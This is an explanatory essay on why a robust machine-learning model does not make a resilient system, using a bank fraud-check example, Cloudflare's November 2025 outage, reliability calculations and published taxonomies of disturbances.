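# Resilience in systems that use machine learning: why a robust model is not enough

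## What is resilience, and how does it differ from model robustness?

In engineering, resilience is the ability of a system to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to disturbances while maintaining its essential service. A disturbance is any event or change that can degrade that service, whether an accident or an attack. Writers on machine learning often use "resilience" more narrowly to mean model robustness, which is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs are noisy, manipulated or unlike the data it learned from. Robustness in this sense is a property of the model alone, whereas resilience is a property of the whole service, most of which consists of other components.

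### One request through an ML-enabled system

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ML-enabled system" for software that needs at least one machine-learning component to do its job. Other papers, including *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), use "AI-enabled system" to mean much the same thing.

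For example, a bank might use a model to screen card payments for fraud. When a customer taps a card in a shop, the terminal sends the bank a record of the amount, merchant, time and card. The model can't use this record directly, so a data pipeline looks up the card's history in a database and computes features, which are numbers such as the sum spent on the card in the past hour. Serving software, which keeps the model in memory and answers requests over the network, passes the features to the model. The model returns an estimated probability of fraud, such as 0.83. A post-processing step compares this number with a threshold and converts it into a code for "approve", "decline" or "hold". The payment application acts on the code, and if the payment is held, a fraud analyst phones the customer. A chatbot built on a large language model has a similar structure, but instead of computing features,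 it often uses a retrieval step that fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

Lewis and colleagues group the data pipeline, the model and any post-processing together as the "ML component". The components outside it are the software that supplies the data, the software that uses its output, and a monitoring component that raises an alert when, for example, the incoming data drift. The model is one step in the middle of this chain, and any other step can fail while the model works perfectly.

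A developer can judge only part of a system's quality from the ML component alone. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from standards and earlier studies, merged them into 80 groups, and assessed where each group could be tested. They found 44 groups testable on the ML component and 10 testable only on the complete system. They also marked 65 as system qualities that place requirements on the component, a category that overlaps heavily with the 44. When they asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test, predictive quality, chiefly accuracy, made up about 19% of the 128 answers, while availability came up once and drift twice. The sample is small, and the question mixed what people do with what they think they should do, but the answers lean clearly enough toward the model.

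It helps to sort the parts of such a system into four layers.

| Layer | In the fraud check | A disturbance that can start there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained classifier that produces the score | Fraudsters shape their purchases to score low |
| Surrounding software and data | Payment records, data pipeline, card histories, serving software, threshold step, payment application, monitoring | A software update leaves the currency field empty |
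| Infrastructure and suppliers | Servers, networks, the cloud provider, outside sellers of data or models | A data centre loses power |
| Organisation | Fraud analysts, engineers on call, the managers who set thresholds and budgets | The one engineer who understands the pipeline resigns |

Although the layers are a convenient way to divide the system, Owotogbe and colleagues point out that robustness failures can come from interactions among layers and components, not only from the model. Their study also gives a small example of how easily the outer layers are overlooked. They distilled 43 requirements for auditing robustness from 74 publications and presented them to 128 practitioners, whose comments led them to add one more, on external components and supply chains.

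### Model robustness

Researchers who want to prove robustness use a strict definition. Let *f* be a classifier that takes an input *x*, a list of *n* numbers, and returns a score for each possible class. Its prediction, written argmax *f*(*x*), is the class with the highest score. *f* is locally robust at *x* if, in the form given in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026),

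$$\forall x' \in \mathbb{R}^n:\quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{argmax} f(x') = \operatorname{argmax} f(x).$$

In words, the prediction stays the same for every perturbation of size at most ε. The subscript *p* determines how size is measured. Most work sets *p* to infinity, which lets every number in the input change by up to ε at once. *FocusBranch* (2026), a method for verifying image classifiers, counts pixels instead, so its guarantee covers any change to at most ε pixels. If the bank scales its features from 0 to 1 and picks ε = 0.01 with *p* at infinity, a proof for one payment covers every possible payment whose features are all within 0.01 of that payment's.

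This guarantee is strong but covers only a small region. It requires the model's answers to match one another, not to be correct, so a model that passed every payment as legitimate would satisfy the formula everywhere. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses a variant that requires the prediction to equal the correct label throughout the region. The guarantee also holds for only one input at a time. Designers would like a guarantee for every input, called global robustness, but according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the tools for proving it do not scale to networks as large as those that local tools can handle. The usual substitute is to check a set of inputs and treat the result as an estimate. Even local robustness often cannot be proved for hard cases with a reasonable amount of computation.

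Robustness in a looser sense also covers distribution shift, where the data in use come to differ from the data in development. Holiday shopping would cause such a shift for the bank. Testers usually measure this kind of robustness rather than prove it. A model passes if its accuracy on data from the changed distribution, *Q*, is at least τ, the lowest acceptable accuracy. This test averages over many inputs, whereas the formula above considers the worst case around one input, so a model can pass either test and fail the other. Owotogbe and colleagues add that robustness is specific to a condition. A classifier that handles random noise in an image may still fail in fog, so a claim of robustness has to name what is being tested, the change it faces and the result that counts as acceptable.

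Neither test includes time as a variable. Each records only whether the model passes or fails, not how long the service stays down after a failure, what customers get in the meantime, or whether the same failure happens again.

### Reliability, fault tolerance and resilience

Two related terms, reliability and fault tolerance, come from dependable computing, an older field that studies how to get trustworthy service from fallible parts. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and fault tolerance as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. A failure is a departure from correct service that the user experiences, and a fault is its underlying cause. Resilience also covers what happens when the service fails anyway, and what the people who run it change afterwards.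 A fraud check that answers correctly all year is reliable. It is fault-tolerant if it continues to do so after losing one of its two servers. It is resilient if, after losing both, it keeps essential payments moving by a cruder method, returns within the hour and is better prepared for the next loss.

The meaning of resilience has changed. In their 2004 scheme, Avižienis and colleagues listed it as a synonym for fault tolerance. Baxter, in *Resilience Engineering*, describes it more broadly as the persistence of a system's dependability when the system faces changes. The reason for wanting a broader term was already in the 2004 scheme, because the faults a design can tolerate depend on those its designers assumed, and the faults that occur in operation may be different.

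Resilience also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance by whether an outside agent, such as a repairer, is involved. They note that repair counts as fault tolerance once the system includes the people who do it. So a bank that counts its engineers and analysts as part of the fraud check has means of recovery that the software alone lacks.

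### Prepare, absorb, recover, adapt

The four abilities in the definition of resilience come from disaster policy. In 2011 the United States had 14 weather and climate events that each cost more than $1 billion. A National Research Council committee wrote *Disaster Resilience* (2012) with such events in mind, and defined a community's resilience as its ability to plan for harmful events, absorb them, recover from them and adapt to them more successfully. The report's running text joins these abilities with "and", but its boxed definition uses "or". Under the "or" wording, a town that rebuilds the same houses on the same flood plain after every flood could count as resilient because it recovers.

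Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, treated the list as four successive stages and applied it to AI. Suppose the database of card histories fails. Preparation took place months earlier, when the bank assessed the risk, simulated the loss, set up detection, removed known weaknesses and arranged backups. Absorption starts within seconds. The pipeline can no longer compute its features, so the service falls back on a few fixed rules about amount and merchant. This planned reduction in service is called graceful degradation, and designers can prepare a series of progressively reduced states that keep core operations running longest. During recovery, engineers restore the database, check the features and return payments to the model as quickly and cheaply as they can. During adaptation, the bank changes the system, perhaps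 by keeping a second copy of the histories elsewhere. This stage has no natural end, since the National Research Council's committee held that no one can ever mark resilience as completed.

Model robustness helps almost entirely in the absorption stage, and only against disturbances that reach the model as altered inputs. Moskalenko and colleagues criticize many papers on AI resilience for treating it only as robustness to adversarial attacks or injected faults. They say a resilient system must also detect disturbances, degrade gracefully, recover quickly and improve under stress.

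Some of this could still be built into the model. Moskalenko and colleagues start from the hypothesis that AI systems can be resilient by nature if engineers choose the right architecture and training, whereas traditional systems need additional protective mechanisms. They conclude from a review of published methods that AI systems have this potential. Their evidence is therefore more about what designers could build into a model than about how complete services have performed in use.

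### Two traditions behind one word

Two lines of work gave the word its present meanings, and they differ over what kind of trouble a designer should have in mind.

Systems engineers and security specialists think of resilience as withstanding disturbances and recovering from them. In *System Resilience*, Brtis, Cureton and colleagues report the definition of a working group at INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body: the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity. The objectives are to avoid adversity, withstand it and recover from it. Brtis and colleagues list some fifty techniques for meeting these objectives, from redundancy to deception. The list includes fault tolerance, which was once a synonym for resilience. In security, the standard definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *cyber resiliency* entry lists four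 abilities (anticipate, withstand, recover, adapt) and covers attacks and compromises as well as ordinary stresses. Both fields aim to turn resilience into an engineering requirement that specifies the adversity, the capability to preserve and the level to maintain, so that someone else can check the result.

Resilience engineering grew out of safety research around the turn of the century, with Erik Hollnagel and David Woods among its founders. Its researchers study people at work in places such as emergency rooms, space mission control and the operations teams of large websites. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* gives a working definition of a resilient system as one that adjusts how it functions before, during or after a disturbance and so keeps performing as required. Woods uses a stricter definition in *Essential Characteristics of Resilience*, his chapter in the field's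 founding book. He argues that all systems adapt to something, so he reserves the word for how well a system handles disruptions that fall outside what it already has mechanisms to adapt to. On this view, the bank's fallback rules for a lost database are good engineering but not resilience, because someone foresaw the loss. The bank's resilience would be how well it handled a fraud that nobody had imagined.

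These engineering approaches overlap with resilience engineering, but they put less weight on people. Brtis and colleagues consider unexpected as well as expected adversity, and their fifty techniques include human participation because people can think agilely. NIST describes cyber resiliency engineering as a discipline to apply together with resilience engineering. Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that adapting when plans break down is a fundamentally human capability, even when technology assists it, and warns that pressure to follow procedure weakens it.

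Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026), in *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, go further and argue that the apparent disagreement is largely about wording. They gathered 484 conceptualisations of resilience from 88 review papers and found the same elements recurring: something of value, a negative event, actions in response, and constraints on those actions. This finding calls for some caution because they set out to show convergence. Shared vocabulary also does not settle how far preparing for known disturbances helps with unknown ones.

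### Woods's four concepts

In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015), Woods sorted the technical uses of "resilience" into four groups. The first is rebound, the return to equilibrium after a trauma. The second is robustness. The third is graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, which a system shows when surprise challenges its boundaries. The fourth is sustained adaptability, the ability of some network architectures to keep adapting to new surprises as conditions evolve.

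Rebound and robustness are the two familiar senses of resilience. The fraud check rebounds when it returns to normal after an outage, and it is robust when it absorbs a wide range of disturbances without an outage. Model robustness is a special case of robustness that covers only one component of the system, the model.

Graceful extensibility is a system's capacity to adapt when events exceed what was planned for. It is easy to confuse with graceful degradation, which is a planned retreat to a lesser service. Woods argues in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) that every system has finite resources and therefore a boundary, whose position its owners tend to misjudge. The danger near the boundary is saturation, when current demands have used up the capacity to respond to new ones. Suppose the bank's analysts can clear 400 held payments an hour and a new fraud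 produces 2,000. In a brittle organisation, the queue grows, good customers find their cards blocked, and the service suddenly collapses. A more extensible one borrows staff from another department, lets small payments through and writes a temporary rule by the evening. Even then, the effort can fail in ways that Woods describes. The response may lag behind events. Teams may work at cross-purposes, with sales staff loosening the thresholds that fraud staff have just tightened. Or managers may keep relying on an old understanding of the fraud that the evidence already contradicts.

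Sustained adaptability means keeping this capacity for years. The bank has it if it can still stretch after each of the many changes it will make to its model, suppliers and products.

The four do not always improve together. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder. Woods finds a deeper form of this trade-off in work by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle on systems that optimisation has made robust to the disturbances their designers expected but fragile to the rest. A bank might face the first kind of trade-off if it required a new robustness proof for every version of its model. The proofs would make each release harder to fool with small perturbations, but they could also delay a replacement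 model when fraud changes.

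## Why does a robust model not make a resilient system?

A bank with faster verification tools could avoid the delays that robustness proofs cause, but a guarantee about the model would still protect the service against only some disturbances.

### The argument in steps

A proof that a model *f* is robust covers the inputs within ε of some *x*, and a test for distribution shift covers inputs that a tester chose. Either result applies only to those inputs and that version of *f*.

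Many disturbances are not inputs in such a set. If the serving software crashes, *f* receives no input. If a faulty release sends payments to last year's model, the bank is running a different function, to which the proof does not apply. If a programmer reverses the comparison with the threshold, the model still correctly returns 0.83, but the fraudulent payment goes through. *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) lists wrong routing between model versions and sudden delays among the ways a service can fail even when its model is sound, and argues that most failures in production start outside the model. It is an opinion piece and gives no counts, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

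Stale data are a harder case, because the model receives an input that looks ordinary. Suppose a thief has used a card fourteen times in the past hour, but the table of card histories stopped updating yesterday. The pipeline reports no recent purchases, so the model returns a low score, which would be right if the card had not been used. Robustness training cannot fix this, because a model that gave the same answer for zero and fourteen purchases would have lost a useful sign of fraud. Developers can train a model to cope with a feature that the pipeline marks as missing, but catching a wrong value that looks exactly like a right one takes other information, such as when the table last changed.

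Even when a disturbance is an altered input, robustness concerns only whether the model's answer stays the same. A classifier with a guarantee for inputs up to distance ε still returns an answer at distance 2ε, and nothing in that answer shows that the input is outside the guarantee. Detection, recovery and adaptation all need separate work. Moskalenko and colleagues found that nearly all publications on verifying AI systems dealt with robustness, and that nobody had yet verified how fast a system recovers.

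Robustness is therefore not sufficient for resilience, nor is it strictly necessary. Suppose tiny changes to a purchase can fool a bank's fraud model, but the bank compares approvals with fraud reports every hour, holds large payments so an analyst can phone the customer, and retrains the model each night. Customers may lose little even though the model is fragile. This works only because the bank has some time and a fallback, meaning a simpler model, rule or human process that takes over when the main model cannot be used or trusted. When a robot's next movement is a few milliseconds away, nobody has time to step in, so the model's own tolerance of errors may be the only protection.

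### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. One of its filters is a machine-learned model that gives every request a bot score, an estimate of whether a program or a person sent it. Website owners use the score to decide which requests to block. On 18 November 2025, a fault in the supply of data to this model stopped most of the network's core traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published a post-mortem the same day and called the outage its worst since 2019. ThousandEyes (2025), Cisco's network-monitoring service, listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

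The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits of a request that the model considers. Bot operators change their tactics quickly, so a database query regenerated the file every five minutes and the network copied it to all its machines. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database, which worked as long as it could see the table in only one place. At 11:05 UTC engineers began to roll out a permissions change intended to make database queries safer. The change also made the columns of an underlying copy of the table visible, so the query returned duplicates and the number of rows more than doubled.

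The model normally used about 60 features. To save time, the proxy software that handles each request reserved memory for at most 200 features. The bad file exceeded this limit. The code correctly produced an error, but the program had no instructions for handling it, so it stopped. Visitors to working websites got error pages.

The company was moving its customers to a new version of the proxy at the time, and the new version returned errors. The old version kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors. The old version's failure is an example of silent degradation, in which a system keeps producing output on time and in the right format, but the output gets worse.

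An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors, and people were investigating a minute later. Finding the cause took about two hours. The change in permissions was reaching the database machines gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine ran the query. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error, so the engineers suspected a large attack. The company's status page, which ran on another company's infrastructure, also went down by coincidence, and some of the team took this as a further sign of an attack. Early on, the engineers worked on repairing a storage service that was failing only because it relied on the proxy.

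At 13:05 the engineers routed that storage service and a login product around the new proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24, tested an old one, and had it running across the network by 14:30. The last affected services returned at 17:06. Other parts of the system had made the outage worse. Debugging tools used so much processor time on the errors that the remaining responses slowed down, and most customers could not log in to their control panel because the login page used another Cloudflare product that had failed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published in December, puts the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes, less than the post-mortem's timeline suggests. It also mentions a second outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind the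 network for about 25 minutes.

No robustness training would have prevented the November outage. The definition of robustness covers changes to the numbers in an input of fixed length *n*, but this fault changed the list of features itself. The new proxy stopped before the model could score anything because the file held more than 200 features, and it would have stopped even if the model had never mistaken a person for a bot. The old proxy gave every request a score of zero, whatever the request contained, so the problem was not how the model judged unusual traffic.

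Cloudflare's remedies all lie outside the model. The company said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, add more switches to turn features off across the network, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors. It later explained that if a file exceeds the limit, the system is now meant to return to a known good version or, failing that, let traffic through without a score. In May 2026 Cloudflare reported that its product teams had reviewed their failure modes and made the last good configuration the first fallback wherever possible.

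The missing error handling was an ordinary software bug, but the model's requirements also shaped the incident. The model could keep up with new bots only if every machine received fresh features within minutes, and the same fast route carried the bad file to all of them.

*Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, analyzes the event using resilience engineering. It treats the limit of 200 as a case of saturation, Woods's term for when a system has run out of capacity to respond, and points out that operators discover some limits only by crossing them. It also observes that the component at fault existed to protect customers. Such components do more good than harm on the whole, but each adds complexity and so creates new ways to fail. Cloudflare's approach has this drawback, and any estimate of the value of protective mechanisms should include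 it.

### How much is a better model worth?

A small calculation shows how the parts of a service combine. Suppose the fraud check gives the right outcome only if five things go right for a payment. The features are fresh (probability 0.98), the feature definitions match the version of the model (0.99), the serving software responds in time (0.995), the payment application uses the output correctly (0.99) and the model is correct (0.95). These figures are invented. If the five are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

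$$0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.995 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 0.908.$$

About 92 payments in 1,000 go wrong. A perfect model would raise the last factor to 1 and the product to 0.956, leaving 44 failures in 1,000 that work on the model could not prevent. Vardhan proposes a shorter version of the same structure, in which reliability is model quality (here 0.95) multiplied by system integrity (here 0.956).

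Now keep the imperfect model and add a detector that catches 70% of failures, whatever their source, and a fallback that gives the right outcome in 85% of the cases it receives. If *p* is the original success rate, *d* the detection rate and *b* the success rate of the fallback, the new total is

$$p + (1-p)\,d\,b \approx 0.908 + 0.092 \times 0.70 \times 0.85 \approx 0.963.$$

The detector catches about 64 of the 92 failures and the fallback corrects 55 of those, so 37 remain. These two mediocre additions do slightly better than a perfect model because they act on failures from all five sources, while a perfect model removes only the failures the model causes. Combining them with a perfect model would give 0.982.

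The comparison depends on the model already being fairly good. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the detector and fallback reach only 0.905, while a perfect model still reaches 0.956. A team whose model is clearly the weakest part should improve the model first.

The example so far assumes that the detector raises no false alarms. Correct answers outnumber failures by about ten to one in this service, so even a low rate of false alarms replaces many correct answers with a worse fallback. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, the fallback mishandles about 7 more payments in 1,000 and the total drops to 0.956, the same as with the perfect model. A rate of about 40% removes the whole benefit. In an Amazon Web Services outage that Surfing Complexity also discusses, automatic health checks similarly marked working servers as failed again and again, and the system took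 them out of service when it needed their capacity. Engineers had to switch off the automatic removal by hand.

Correlation between failures in the five original steps changes the average success rate little. The rate is 0.905 if no two failures ever hit the same payment, and 0.95 if all the other steps' failures fall on payments that the model would have got wrong anyway. Correlation between the main system and its protection does much more damage. If the fallback rules use the same stale card histories as the model, and so are right on only 40% of the failures they receive, the overall success rate falls from 0.963 to 0.934. If the detector also relies on those histories and catches only 30% of failures, the rate is 0.919, hardly better than with no protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes components fail together when they were supposed to be independent.

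The calculation also leaves out when the errors happen. A service that is right on 96.3% of payments could produce a few errors every minute, or it could work perfectly all year apart from nearly two weeks of total failure. Customers would experience these very differently.

### The case for building resilience into the model

The detector and fallback in this example were separate components, but a designer could try to put both inside the model. This idea underlies Moskalenko and colleagues' hypothesis that AI systems can be resilient by nature. It is appealing after the Cloudflare outage because a model that tolerates a disturbance by itself responds at once and does not need another component that could fail.

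Moskalenko and colleagues support the hypothesis by identifying methods for each stage of resilience. To help a model absorb hardware faults, developers can train it to spread what it learns over many neurons, so that no single neuron is essential. To detect damage, the system can compare the model's loss on stored diagnostic examples with a reference value. To degrade gracefully, a classifier that cannot identify the type of fraud can assign a broader category such as "suspicious", or the system can switch to a simpler model that copes better with sudden change. To recover and adapt, the model can use continual learning, which means it keeps training on new data while limiting how much it forgets.

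Their conclusion is more cautious than the hypothesis. They say each method has drawbacks and the methods do not always combine. One study in their review found that adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading examples, made a network more robust to noisy data but reduced the tolerance of hardware faults that the network had gained from other training. Another found that adapting a model to a new domain without labels made it easier to attack. Their detailed review also leaves out established methods for tolerating software design faults. The omission is reasonable in a survey of AI-specific threats, but it means the evidence for the hypothesis does not address a fault like Cloudflare's.

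Newer experiments in *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) give a better idea of how much hardware error a model can tolerate. They tested embodied AI, meaning robots and other agents that act in a physical or simulated world. Such agents often run on batteries. Lowering the voltage of their chips saves energy, but some signals then arrive too late and flip bits in the results. The main test subject was JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*. Its language model, with about 7.9 billion parameters, plans subtasks such as collecting logs before making a pickaxe, and a controller with 61 million parameters chooses each action. The researchers flipped random bits in the output of the models' calculations and ran each trial at least 100 times.

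The planner's success rate collapsed when about one bit in 50 million was wrong, while the controller withstood errors up to about one bit in 10,000, a rate some 5,000 times higher. This is partly because a bad plan can misdirect hundreds of actions, whereas the controller makes a new decision at every step and can correct the last one. It is also partly because a few of the planner's internal values are far larger than the rest, and its normalisation steps, which rescale values by their average size or spread, can carry one large error across a whole layer. The controller's tolerance varied with the task. Errors did little harm while the agent was looking for trees, but they could ruin the precise series of strokes needed to chop one down.

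Xie and colleagues then added two protections. At 0.75 volts, below the normal 0.9, the unprotected agent almost never succeeded. The first protection was a row of simple circuits at the output of the chip's calculating units that set any impossibly large result to zero. Averaged over eight tasks, this restored 71% of the error-free success rate. The second multiplied some of the planner's weights by a fixed matrix that spreads the unusually large values evenly without changing what the planner computes. With both protections, the agent reached 97% of its error-free success rate.

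The second measure is good evidence for the hypothesis because it needed no retraining and no extra work while the agent was running. The first is an added protective mechanism, though it increased the chip's area by only 0.08%. The design also relies on outside protection. The researchers assumed that error-correcting codes keep the memory reliable, and they ran the small network that decides when to lower the controller's voltage at full voltage, to protect it from the errors it helps manage. Running that network at full voltage avoids the common-cause problem in the fraud example. CREATE therefore shows that a model can absorb a great deal of one kind of disturbance, with modest help from the hardware.

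Repairing a task that has gone wrong is a different ability, and *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measured it in ten methods for controlling household agents. The agents attempted 400 simulated tasks, such as moving objects between rooms, while the researchers disturbed the instructions, the objects and the surroundings. The main measure, recovery cost, adds up the extra planning, movement and risk from when a task leaves its normal course until it returns, relative to the work that remained. Disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. Reflexion and CoPAL, two of the methods, had nearly the same success rate (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 4.8 times CoPAL's. No method was best on every measure. For example, the most stable method had a high recovery cost, while the method that tolerated the least stress had a fairly low one.

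These agents can often repair a failed step, which goes beyond robustness in the narrow sense. How well they do so seems to depend on more than the language model they use. When the researchers tried three language models, the stronger ones completed more tasks, but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses stayed similar. All three had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models. The researchers' improvements also came from additions around the model. One added layer watched for stalled progress and repeated errors and gave the planner hints. It cut recovery cost by 43%, from 59.1 to 33.7, but task completion under stress fell from 0.887 to 0.819. Another addition, designed for high stress, raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but nearly tripled recovery cost.

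### Why learning alone is not enough

A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that future models will learn to handle whatever these layers do now. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, give a theoretical reason for doubt. They consider mobile phone networks, but the argument applies to any model trained to minimise average loss. If θ stands for the model's parameters, ω for a situation, *L* for the loss and ℙ for the probability of each situation, training tries to minimise

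$$R(\theta)=\int_\Omega L(\omega,\theta)\,\mathbb{P}(\mathrm{d}\omega).$$

They prove that as the probability of a set of situations approaches zero, so does that set's share of this total. Suppose an event affects one payment in ten million and does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. It adds as much to the average loss as one ordinary mistake in every 10,000 payments, so training gives it no more weight than that. A designer who knew about the event could give it extra weight, but an event that nobody has imagined has no known probability and no examples to train on.

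The proof is about what training rewards, which can differ from what a model can do. A model may handle an unfamiliar event using abilities it learned for other purposes. Matthiesen and colleagues concede this, and accept that suitably trained language models might handle a large class of such events. They still expect the most extreme ones to require something beyond current machine learning. This expectation is a judgement, and it has become harder to assess as models have improved.

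The other option is for the model to keep learning after the event. It then needs feedback on how well its actions work in the new conditions, and trying out actions leads to mistakes. If the model controls a phone network during a disaster, such a mistake could cut off rescue workers at a critical moment.

Learning also depends on the rest of the system. A model can relearn only if a pipeline delivers new data, a person or another system supplies correct labels, computers are available for training, and a release process puts the retrained model into service. Any of these can fail, and the disturbance that made relearning necessary may have damaged them. Attackers can also exploit relearning. Moskalenko and colleagues describe attacks that feed a model false data made to look like natural drift, and say that existing drift detectors cannot tell the two apart. Under such an attack, a model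 that adapts more readily is easier to mislead.

Putting the evidence together suggests the following division of labour.

| Disturbance | What the model can do | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to inputs, accidental or hostile | Absorb them up to the size that its training or proof covers | A check for larger changes |
| Bit errors during calculation | Absorb many of them | Range checks in the hardware, reliable memory |
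| A failed step in an agent's task | Often replan and try again | A monitor for stalled progress |
| Gradual drift | Relearn | Trustworthy new data and a safe release process |
| Plausible but stale data | Very little | A record of when the data last changed |
| A crash, wrong version or malformed file | Nothing, because the right model is not running | Validation, a way back to the last good version, a fallback |
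| A rare event that nobody foresaw | Uncertain, probably more if the model is a capable general one | People or tools that can improvise a response |

The last row could change the most. Surfing Complexity describes a new group of tools that use language models to diagnose and repair incidents, which is some of the work of the engineer on call. In November 2025 such a tool might have noticed sooner that the feature file had grown. It would have needed access to the file, permission to restore an old one, and a place to run that the outage could not reach. The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the outage also affected OpenAI and Anthropic, and a tool that depended on either company's models might have been unavailable too.

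## How do published taxonomies divide up resilience?

Much of a service's protection must come from outside the model, but designers still have to decide which disturbances to protect against. A taxonomy can help them identify disturbances that nobody planned for and match each kind of disturbance with a defence. Some published taxonomies classify disturbances, others classify defences, and a few from 2026 classify failures that engineers have already seen.

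### What a taxonomy is for

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, set two requirements for a failure taxonomy. An engineer who meets a new bug should be able to place it without forcing it into a category, and the category should suggest where to look for the cause and what kind of tool would detect it. The second requirement led them to reject a scheme based on symptoms, because it would group failures that need different remedies. For example, two of the failures they studied produce the error code for too many requests. One occurs when all the clients retry at the same moment, and the remedy is to make them wait for random intervals. The other occurs because a counter of active requests never goes down after an error, so the counter has to be repaired.

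*AI Assurance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to testing. Testers need to compare a system's answers with its documents to find unsupported answers, and repeat runs to find answers that vary. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, goes further and calls for an exhaustive taxonomy of perturbations for each domain, with root causes and suggested remedies.

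A scheme with several separate axes has an advantage over a list of disturbances, which can include only those people have thought of. A combination of values on the axes can describe an event that nobody has yet seen.

### A mismatch between two embedding models

One disturbance makes a good test for all the schemes. Suppose a bank's chatbot uses a retrieval step to find help articles. An embedding model converts each article into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The stored vectors form the retrieval index. When a customer asks a question *q*, a model *g* converts it in the same way, and the retriever ranks each article *d* by cosine similarity:

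$$s(q,d)=\frac{g(q)\cdot h(d)}{\|g(q)\|\,\|h(d)\|}.$$

Here *h* is the model that encoded the articles. The ranking makes sense only if *g* and *h* map the same meanings to the same directions, so people usually use one model for both.

An overnight job might rebuild the index with a new model, *h*, while questions are still embedded with the old model, *g*. In a toy version with two numbers per vector, *g* places refunds at (1, 0) and fees at (0, 1), and *h* swaps the two positions. Each model separates the topics perfectly, but a question about refunds scores 0 against the article on refunds and 1 against the article on fees.

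*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a real case in which a company's scheduled job switched to a newer embedding model for the index but left the old one in place for queries. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned its usual number of documents, since some always rank highest, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

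The case is hard to classify because nobody attacked the system, the customers and documents had not changed, and each model worked as its makers intended.

### Schemes that sort disturbances

Moskalenko and colleagues organise AI resilience under six headings: threats, phases, principles, properties, indicators and tools. They classify threats as drift, faults or adversarial attacks.

Published taxonomies classify drift according to which probability changes. Let *X* be the inputs and *y* the correct output. In real concept drift, *P*(*y* | *X*) changes, as when thieves start making purchases that used to be typical of honest customers. In covariate shift, *P*(*X*) changes but *P*(*y* | *X*) does not, as when holiday shopping brings more large payments that are no more suspicious than before. In prior-probability shift, *P*(*y*) changes, for example because fraud becomes rarer or a new type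 appears. Drift can also be sudden, gradual or recurring, which affects how quickly a model must relearn.

Faults may be physical, or they may come from design mistakes, from outside influences on the hardware or software, or from problems that build up as software ages. Attacks are classified in three separate ways: by purpose (making the system unavailable, making its output wrong, or extracting private information), by strategy (such as altering an input or poisoning the training data), and by how much the attacker knows about the model.

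The embedding mismatch fits two of the main classes. It resembles covariate shift in the language model's input, because the documents that arrive with each question have changed while the right answers have not. Its cause is closer to a design fault, since an engineer set up the job wrongly. The choice of class matters because Moskalenko and colleagues pair each one with countermeasures. Those for drift include detectors and several ways to keep learning. A detector that watched the similarity scores could have caught the problem within hours, but retraining the language model to cope with irrelevant documents would have wasted effort. The countermeasures for faults deal mostly with bit errors in hardware. Neither class points an engineer to the easiest defence, which is to store the embedding model's name with the index and compare it with the name of the model that encodes queries.

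A team at Virginia Tech took a simpler approach in FAIREST, a framework for planning tests of AI-enabled systems, which it published through the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a US research network. SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025) calls a disturbance a "catalyst" and divides catalysts into adversarial and non-adversarial ones, each with further attributes. The attributes are meant for testers to vary in experiments and for risk assessors to work through. In SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), Emma Meno, who led the project, describes the taxonomy as a draft.

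The mismatch is non-adversarial if an engineer caused it by accident, and adversarial if an intruder edited the job's settings. Engineers would repair the index the same way in both cases, but after an attack they would also have to find out how the intruder got in, and they would have less reason to trust the logs.

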